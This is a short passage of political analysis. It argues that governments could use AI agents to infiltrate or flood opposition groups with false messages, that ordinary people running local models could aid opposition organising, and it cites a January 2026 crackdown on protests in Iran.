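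Governments have far more money and computing power than their opponents, and they control the networks. They could use AI agents to infiltrate opposition groups or flood them with false messages. This would make it harder for opponents to learn how many others agree with them, and in Kuran's theory, learning this sets off an uprising. Opponents could infer little about how many people will march from ten thousand angry posts if a machine could have written them all.

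In Dragu and Lupu's model, better technology can make a government either safer or more likely to fall. Whether the government or its opponents gain more from AI will depend partly on whether ordinary people can run capable models on their own computers. As long as they can, AI will keep giving opponents new ways to organise.

Better coordination can bring people into the streets, but a mass uprising can succeed only if the ruler still needs people who might refuse to shoot. In January 2026, millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, despite the regime's years of investment in surveillance cameras. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* says the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.
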